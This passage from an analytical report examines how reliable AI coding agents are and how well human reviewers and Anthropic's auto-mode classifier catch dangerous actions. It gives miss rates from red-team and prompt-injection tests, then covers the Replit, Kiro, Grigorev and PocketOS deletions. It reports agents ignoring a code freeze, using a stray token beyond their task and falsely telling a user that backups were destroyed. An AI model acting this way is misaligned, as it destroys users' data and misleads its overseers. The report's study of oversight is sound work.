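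These studies differ in tasks, scoring and software, so comparing them can't establish a trend. They are consistent with the idea that strong models behave predictably on work well within their ability and erratically near its limit. If so, a clean record on easy tasks would overstate an agent's consistency on hard ones. This matters for high-stakes tasks only when they are also hard, which isn't always the case. For example, paying a large invoice may be no harder than paying a small one.

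### When success hides a warning

Organisations can also misread a record that already contains signs of trouble. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged some of the rubber seals meant to contain it in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying, and each safe return made the next decision to fly easier.

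Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved followed official procedures and did not think they were gambling with safety, but they gradually came to treat more damage as acceptable.

Challenger also shows both statistical problems. The shuttle programme had completed 24 flights without losing a crew, but that was too few to show that launching was safe, because 24 successes are compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12%. Those flights had also all launched in much warmer weather than Challenger's last, so they had not tested the shuttle in the cold that stiffened its seals.

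Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) summarises. He argues that companies let unreliable model outputs trigger actions with real consequences, find that this usually works, and then reduce or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read. In his view, organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

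The rule of three doesn't apply to such attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. An agent may process 30,000 harmless emails and then fail on the first one written to deceive it. Giving the agent access to more money also gives attackers more reason to try, so its failure rate may rise with the stakes.

Rehberger describes one way oversight can erode, but he doesn't establish how many organisations have let this happen. Reducing checks after good results can also be a reasonable response to evidence rather than normalization of deviance. One sign of which is happening is how the organisation treats near misses. NASA had evidence of damaged seals but came to treat the damage as normal. If an AI agent tries to delete the wrong folder and a permission prompt stops it, a deployer who records only completed damage will count that session as clean.

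### The case for trusting a long record

If an agent has issued 30,000 correct refunds through the same software, under the same rules and for similar amounts, its record is still strong evidence that it will get the next one right. When people ignore such evidence, they spend time checking work that is almost always right, and some useful work never gets done.

The upper bound is also deliberately pessimistic. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the expected failure rate after 250 clean cases is about 0.4%, a third of the 1.2% bound. A deployer who can absorb an occasional loss and wants the best average result should use the expected rate, while the bound suits one who could not survive being wrong. With either figure, the number of clean cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the stakes.

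In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) accepts that measuring the reliability of safety-critical software is unlikely to be practical in every case. But he argues that where engineers can measure it, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. For agents, a measured failure rate could just as easily show that a task needs more checking as that it needs less.

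People also get responsibility without this kind of proof. New drivers only have to pass a short test, rather than drive 275 million miles without a death. But examiners can rely on long experience of how other people drive after passing the same test. Deployers have much less experience of how a given model's success on small tasks carries over to large ones, and that experience may apply less well to a new model.

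The most useful evidence comes from the new tasks. In the earlier invented example, a deployer loses money by delegating larger tasks if the agent fails at more than 0.39% of them. If the deployer checked about 770 of these tasks and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall to that level. The checks would cost about $15,400 at $20 each, which is less than the largest loss the deployer was considering on one task. The delay may be harder to accept, because larger tasks made up only 4.5% of the pool and the deployer would have to work through about 17,000 tasks of all sizes to find 770 of them.

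## Do people or automated checks catch the rare dangerous action?

A deployer who checks 770 large tasks and records no failures learns something about the agent's reliability only if the checker would have noticed a failure. Failures are harder to notice when the agent is reliable, because almost everything the checker sees is fine. Psychologists studied the same problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before people had to approve AI agents' commands.

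### Why people watch reliable machines badly

In the process plants of the early 1980s, automatic controls did the routine work while an operator watched them and took over if they failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this job was nearly impossible. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when very little happens on the display they are watching. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. A common remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

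A permission prompt is like the log because it requires a response but doesn't ensure that anyone thinks before giving one. But unlike a silent display, it also stops the agent and shows the user the command, so the half-hour limit may not apply to prompts.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs automatic controls because they do the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether they are doing it well. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends her argument to AI agents. People who mostly supervise lose the skill and familiarity they need in the rare cases where supervision matters most.

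*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at spotting faults the software missed. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught these faults very efficiently, whatever the software's reliability.

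*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a version with 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the software caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low one. The researchers had warned participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Participants whose software alternated between the two settings were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the others' detection rate stayed low.

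People paid less attention when the software's reliability never changed, and it made no difference whether that reliability was set high or low. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people pay less attention to a more reliable machine. Even at the high setting, the software missed two faults every ten minutes that the person had to catch, far more than a developer would expect from a good coding agent.

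*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were strongest, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also helps choose or carry out an action. A coding agent chooses its own commands, so it belongs with the kind of automation that left people least able to handle a failure.

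Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people took over, and most used students. Taking over a broken system is also a different task from refusing one bad command. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform with complex systems at work.

### One bad command among many

Direct evidence about permission prompts is scarce. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) reported that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain", but its evidence comes from industry, including statements by Perplexity and Anthropic.

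Anthropic ran the largest experiment and published it in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

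Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's check, in which a second model judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

By these counts, the testers would have added little as a backup to the check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, but would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to catch those as any others. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Some commands may have been hard for both people and the model to catch, for instance because they looked routine.

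About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic interprets this as people getting worse as sessions get longer, which would fit the older research. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of that command at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

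Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. Perhaps they didn't read it, didn't recognise the danger or didn't care. They had no stake in the code, and approving everything was the quickest way to finish. A developer with a live database to lose has more reason to read the commands, and knows which ones look out of place in the project. But people may take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, and outside the laboratory users approve 97% of prompts.

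Anthropic also designed the check and paid for the study. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check and the testers each refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These problems make the exact size of the gap doubtful, but it is hard to see how they could explain all of it. If real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

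An independent experiment also found that people rarely notice when an agent goes wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, in settings such as hiring, healthcare and software development. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, and in some settings experts did worse than other participants. The study doesn't replicate Anthropic's result, because participants had to see through a deceptive agent, which is harder than reading one command.

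If a deployer's reviewers were no better than Anthropic's testers at catching failures, checking 770 tasks without recording a failure would provide only about as much evidence as checking 105 tasks perfectly. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.9%, rather than the 0.39% it would be if reviewers caught every failure.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is close to the alarm that Bainbridge thought necessary. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, run without a check. For riskier actions, the second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

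The model checks what a command would really do and whether the user authorised it. It treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Its default list has more than 20 kinds of action to block, including destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and skipping the review of changes to shared systems. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

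The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning about it before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. However, the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

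Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the check should never approve. It covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own rules. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A model still has to recognise these actions, so the check could still approve one by mistake. In the March tests, before Anthropic announced this category, the check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

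After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns the session to manual approval, or stops the agent if there is no one to ask. This is a sensible limit, but it hands the decision to someone who may not have been following the work. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control of a plant to get a feel for what it was doing. A developer who comes back to a stalled session needs similar time, but may be tempted to click "approve" instead.

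### What the check misses

The most realistic test in the March evaluation used 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed about nine of them (17%), but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the check may be worse at catching those.

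In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic had tried changing the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

The check's miss rate was 17% in March and 11% in August, but the tests differed, so the lower rate doesn't show that the check improved. The August commands were clearly dangerous, while the March ones were a helpful agent's misjudgements, which may look like reasonable steps.

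Auto mode seems to miss far more dangerous actions when instructions are ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous operations tasks, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute the gap between this result and Anthropic's figures to the different workload, not to any error by Anthropic. The test dates from April, before some of Anthropic's improvements. It also doesn't show that people would have done better, since vague instructions are hard for human reviewers to interpret too. But vague instructions are common, so a deployer can't assume that the check will catch 89% of dangerous actions in ordinary work.

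Some of the improvements came from a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic brought in to attack the check. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

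Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the check, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all checks bypassed. By the rule of three, 720 attempts without a success put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. If repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 72 attempts, and the bound rises to about 4%.

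Counts of blocked actions don't show how much danger the check removes either. At Chad Kunsman's company, Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, which Anthropic calls "evidence it's doing real work". But if the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each would include a block even if every action were harmless. Kunsman did tell Vorwerck that the check was right when it stopped him.

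### Harm in real sessions

None of these tests measures whether people who use auto mode suffer less harm. To investigate this, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

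Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved harm rated 7 or higher in severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work and separates serious harm from trivial mistakes.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, though, not of all sessions. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 involve serious harm. If the software flags 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes are equally harmful. This could happen if auto sessions run longer, giving the software more to flag. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do damage, so auto mode's advantage per action could be larger than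 the figures suggest. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the number of sessions and actions in each mode.

The users probably differed too. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users had chosen it, while the manual group included everyone who had never changed the setting. Those who switched may have been more skilled or had better backups. They may also have been doing riskier work, which would make the low figure for auto mode more impressive.

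Manual approval also doesn't guarantee that a person saw the harmful command, since many users had broad allow-rules, which auto mode suspends. Part of the difference may therefore come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison would still be fair for the two settings as people use them, but it would be weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see.

### Does a safer check invite more delegation?

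Auto mode is clearly safer for someone who used to bypass every check, if they go on doing the same work. But Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each command with care. Most users are probably somewhere in between, and the effect on them also depends on whether the added safety changes the work they give the agent.

The testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the check let through 11%, so replacing such reviewers with auto mode would cut losses from these commands to about an eighth. Anthropic reports that people on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (changes submitted for inclusion in the shared code). If dangerous commands also rose by 25%, losses would still be only about 16% of the original. To cancel the gain, the number of dangerous commands multiplied by the average loss from each would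 have to grow almost eightfold. An increase in the number of commands is unlikely to do that, but moving the agent from a test copy to a production system might.

The margin is much smaller on ambiguous work. If the check misses 81% of dangerous actions, a user who previously had no check loses the whole gain by delegating about 25% more of the same work. If a careful reviewer who caught 95% of dangerous commands switched to a check that catches 89%, losses would more than double, even if the reviewer delegated nothing new.

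The 25% figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the extra work, since busy developers may have been more likely to adopt it. The customers Vorwerck interviewed provide more direct evidence, though Anthropic chose them. Nuro had considered skipping permission checks too dangerous to allow, and Kai Zhou had begun building a substitute that sent sensitive actions to a person. He says of his overnight runs that "only auto mode enables this kind of workload". Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, says that staff no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. Both companies gave agents work or freedom from supervision that they had previously withheld, partly because they had a better check.

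This is risk compensation, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Nuro's overnight tasks have a measurable goal, and the agents return changes for review in the morning by engineers, who have also blocked the most destructive commands outright. Whether the company is taking on more risk than before depends on what else the agents can access.

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If people are as inattentive as the testers, this advice would seem to remove the better safeguard where it matters most. But in the flight-simulator experiments, people caught faults very efficiently when watching for them was their only task. So someone whose only task is to check one production change may be much more reliable than someone answering a fiftieth prompt while writing code. Nobody has yet tested this with coding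 agents.

The advice also requires the user to know in advance which sessions have high stakes. Kunsman knows because he opens the session to work on production systems. But other sessions become dangerous partway through. In a long-running session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

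## What happened in the serious agent failures of 2025 and 2026?

In four well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, no check stopped the agent in time. Three agents each deleted a database: one Jason Lemkin had built on the coding service Replit, one that held the records of Alexey Grigorev's online courses, and one at PocketOS, a small software company. In the fourth case, Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly deleted part of a live cloud service.

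Some of these agents used access that the deployer had granted on purpose. Others used access that nobody meant them to have, such as a password left in a file or a default setting that the deployer didn't know about. Risk compensation involves a choice, so it can't explain why an agent had access that the deployer never knew about.

These cases became public because the losses were dramatic, so they can't show how often agents fail. Four such incidents could come from a million sessions with access to live systems or from a billion. Lemkin, Grigorev and the founder of PocketOS all wrote about their losses, but the Kiro outage became known only after employees spoke to a newspaper, and other companies may have kept theirs quiet. Such reports have continued. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

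Choosing severe cases also guarantees that the agents in them had broad access. An agent that wipes an isolated test copy may have made the same mistake as an agent in a severe case, but its owner loses only a few minutes and the press doesn't report it. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether agents with broad access make more mistakes.

All four also concern software and servers, so they don't provide direct evidence about medicine. The OpenClaw owner's story of the lost cryptocurrency tokens concerns finance, but it is unconfirmed.

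### Replit's shared database

Replit's agent builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app for the community. By the seventh day he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and said he wasn't angry about it.

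The next day he complained that the agent had been using invented data and reports to hide bugs. He had also declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, but it kept making changes despite 11 warnings in capital letters and then deleted the database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin was therefore trying to restrict the agent when it did the damage. But the freeze existed only as text in the chat, like Summer Yue's instruction to wait, and Replit had no setting to enforce it.

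The agent also had more access than Lemkin realised. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent experimenting with unfinished code was working on the live records. Replit had built its product that way, and Lemkin, who hadn't widened the agent's access himself, had assumed that the databases were separate.

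The Stack (2025) was sceptical about the incident. It said "production" was too grand a word for a quickly built project, and noted that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database. This was false. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the database had been restored from a backup, and Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. heise online says that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent building the app before the deletion, so the lasting loss may have been smaller.

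Replit made most of the changes afterwards. Within 72 hours its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, easier restoration, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin praised the changes, but told Fortune (2025) that vibe-coded apps weren't yet ready for many commercial uses. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

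SaaStr advised other companies to start agents with minimal permissions and grant more as the agents demonstrated reliability. Minimal permissions might have protected Lemkin's data. But Yue's agent had gained its wider access in just this way, by performing well on tasks too small to reveal the problem.

### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. In December 2025 its Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, went down in one of its regions in mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, and Amazon disputed the report.

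The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers could make this one without it.

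Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. It told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected, and that this made the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the interruption brief and said no customers had enquired about it.

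These accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests, because an overly broad role could explain why the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. They differ mainly on whether the agent's judgement mattered. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but a person might not have chosen to do so on a live service. Neither account describes the original problem in enough detail to tell.

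Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. If so, someone either approved the deletion or had set Kiro not to ask, and the public statements don't show which. Approving the deletion would have been a single error of attention or judgement, but turning off the requests would have meant trusting Kiro to act without approval from then on.

Both accounts have weaknesses. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon has an interest in clearing Kiro of blame because it sells the tool to customers. In Amazon's favour, ordinary automation can do far more damage. In October 2025 a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, and the company blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

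Little is publicly known about Kiro's record before the failure. Amazon had launched it only in July 2025, so engineers had at most about five months of experience with it. Engadget also reports that Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Some engineers may therefore have given Kiro work because managers were tracking its use, regardless of how reliable the engineers thought it was.

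Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training. The review rule restored the kind of check that the newspaper's sources said was missing, but it is consistent with both accounts, because a second reviewer could also stop a person from misusing an overly broad role. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't said who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access for agents.

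The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Separately, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki, so the agent hadn't acted on the site itself.

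Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. According to internal documents seen by CNBC, the company would add "controlled friction" when engineers changed the most critical parts of the shopping site. These statements could both be true if the friction applied to all such changes, whether or not engineers used AI. The separate peer review rule relates to the AWS outage.

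### Grigorev's course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches courses in data engineering and related subjects. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, is the most detailed account of the four, and he blames himself. He writes that he was moving a different website to AWS with the help of Claude Code on the evening of 26 February 2026.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. It records what it has built in a state file. He added the new site to his existing Terraform setup for the course platform, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate. He wanted to save perhaps $5–10 a month. He soon lost data that had taken two and a half years to build up.

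The deletion took several steps:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When Claude ran Terraform, the program found no record of any existing infrastructure and began to build everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude to find and delete only those.
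3. While Claude was doing this, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and put the old state file in place of the current one. He didn't notice.
4. Claude then announced that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, since Terraform had created the duplicates. But the state file now described the real course platform, so the command deleted that.

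Grigorev had read the announcement in step 4 and found it logical. A permission prompt probably would not have prevented the deletion, because he was watching, knew which command was coming, and agreed with it. He lacked a list of what the command would delete.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which raised his bill by about 10%, and support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

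He writes that he "over-relied on the AI agent" and delegated even the destructive commands to it, which removed the last layer of safety. He doesn't say how well Claude had done on earlier Terraform work.

His response was the strictest of the four. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and carries out every destructive action himself. He turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and made backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night an automated process now restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it works. He hasn't given up on agents. "AI assistants are great and saving a lot of time," he told Nolan (2026) for *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*.

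### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In the days after the loss, its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after a product announcement of 23 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the date as 24 April.

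The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password for software, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

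Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete production data and would never have stored it if he had known.

Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault that was. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular operations, so each was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project. He conceded that the process didn't make this choice obvious, and that the easiest path had produced a token with more access than the work required. A token limited to one project might not have helped if that project included the production database, so Crane's complaint about operations is still reasonable.

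Crane seems to have trusted the agent because of its reputation. He emphasised that he was using what he considered the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. When he questioned the agent afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken. As in Yue's case, such a reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but the deletion shows that the rules didn't stop the agent.

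At first the loss looked permanent. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

On 27 April he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data". The data was therefore probably all recovered after about three days, by which time the rental companies had lost a weekend, but nobody independent appears to have checked that the recovery was complete.

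Railway changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and customers can undo them until then. Its website already worked this way, but the older route the agent used did not. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. In his account, written before the recovery, Crane mentions contacting lawyers but no change in how PocketOS uses agents.

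### Which failures came from trust?

The table separates what each deployer had knowingly handed over from what the agent could do by accident.

| Case | What the deployer knowingly granted | What nobody intended | Lasting loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Building and changing an app, until the code freeze | Access to live records during testing | Some working time |
| Kiro | Changes to a live service, according to the *Financial Times*' sources | A role with broader permissions than expected, according to Amazon | Up to 13 hours of one service in one region |
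| Grigorev | Running Terraform, including its delete command | The old state file, which aimed that command at the course platform | About a day of service and a larger AWS bill |
| PocketOS | Routine work on a test copy | A token with power over the whole account | About three days of disruption for the company and its customers |

Grigorev's case is the clearest example of someone deliberately giving an agent access. He gave Claude a powerful tool, knew that the tool managed his production system, and let Claude act. This was risk compensation only if he relied on Claude more because it had come to seem safer. The word "over-relied" suggests that, but he could also have been in a hurry. The Kiro case is also one of deliberate access if the newspaper's sources are right, but if Amazon is right, the outage was at least partly due to access given by accident.

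At PocketOS, Crane assigned the agent a task that seemed to put only a test copy at risk, and he was wrong about how much the agent could destroy. He hadn't accepted a larger possible loss, as the deployer in the threshold model does, so this isn't a case of risk compensation. Lemkin made a similar mistake about the shared database, although he had chosen to let the agent build almost everything.

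None of the four deployers published a count of the agent's earlier successes and failures on similar work, so none of these cases documents the whole sequence that Yue described, from small successes to a larger task. That sequence may still have occurred, since people writing about a disaster tend to start on the day it happened. But these cases don't prove that good records make people reckless.

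As agents become more reliable, deployers may deliberately grant them more access, but they have no reason to leave more tokens where agents can find them. Harm from accidental access should therefore fall, unless people run so many more agents that dangerous encounters increase faster than the failure rate falls.

The agent's freedom to act without approval connects the two. An agent that must ask before each command can still find a stray token, but a person has a chance to notice when it asks to delete something during a job about login credentials. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask. The chance that a person would catch the request may be small, since testers in Anthropic's experiment refused few dangerous commands.

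### How the data came back

In all three database cases the data came back, but the deployer had reason to believe it was gone. Lemkin believed a false statement from the agent. For Grigorev and Crane, the operation that deleted the database also deleted the visible backups, and each depended on a copy held by the hosting company. Grigorev hadn't tested whether he could restore his data from a backup. He writes that without the hosting company's copy, he would have permanently lost the records of his older courses.

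Luck therefore kept the damage from these failures well below what the agents' actions could have caused. Someone who counts only lasting damage would rate Grigorev's case as a day of downtime, although the same command could have permanently erased two and a half years of his records.

Public summaries can also err by overstating the losses. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that includes AI-generated summaries. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. The monitor's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* says that Grigorev lost his data, although his post-mortem describes how AWS restored it.

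## Are the remaining failures concentrated where they do most harm?

Several incidents of agents deleting databases can give the impression that agents now fail rarely but badly. This could mean that a larger share of failures is severe, that severe failures cause a larger share of the total harm, or that severe failures have become more numerous or more harmful in absolute terms. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

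The invented figures below, for one company's agent over a month, show how the number of failures can be a poor guide to the harm they do. Each minor failure costs $50 and each severe one costs $5,000.

| Situation | Minor failures | Severe failures | Severe share of failures | Severe share of harm | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent | 98 | 2 | 2% | 67% | $14,900 |
| Better agent, same work | 10 | 1 | 9% | 91% | $5,500 |
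| Better agent, riskier work | 10 | 4 | 29% | 98% | $20,500 |
| Old agent, three times the work | 294 | 6 | 2% | 67% | $44,700 |

If the better agent does the same work, it avoids most of the minor failures and half of the severe ones. Severe failures then make up a larger share of all failures and cause a larger share of the harm, but total harm falls by almost two-thirds. The threshold model produced the same harmless kind of concentration, with large failures causing a larger share of a much smaller total loss.

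If the company moves the better agent to riskier work, all three claims are true and total harm rises. If it only gives the old agent three times as much work, severe failures triple but neither share changes. A deployer can use the shares to decide which tasks to check, but needs the absolute figures to tell whether people are being hurt more.

### A million tool calls

The best evidence about how much high-stakes work agents do comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covered Claude Code and agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

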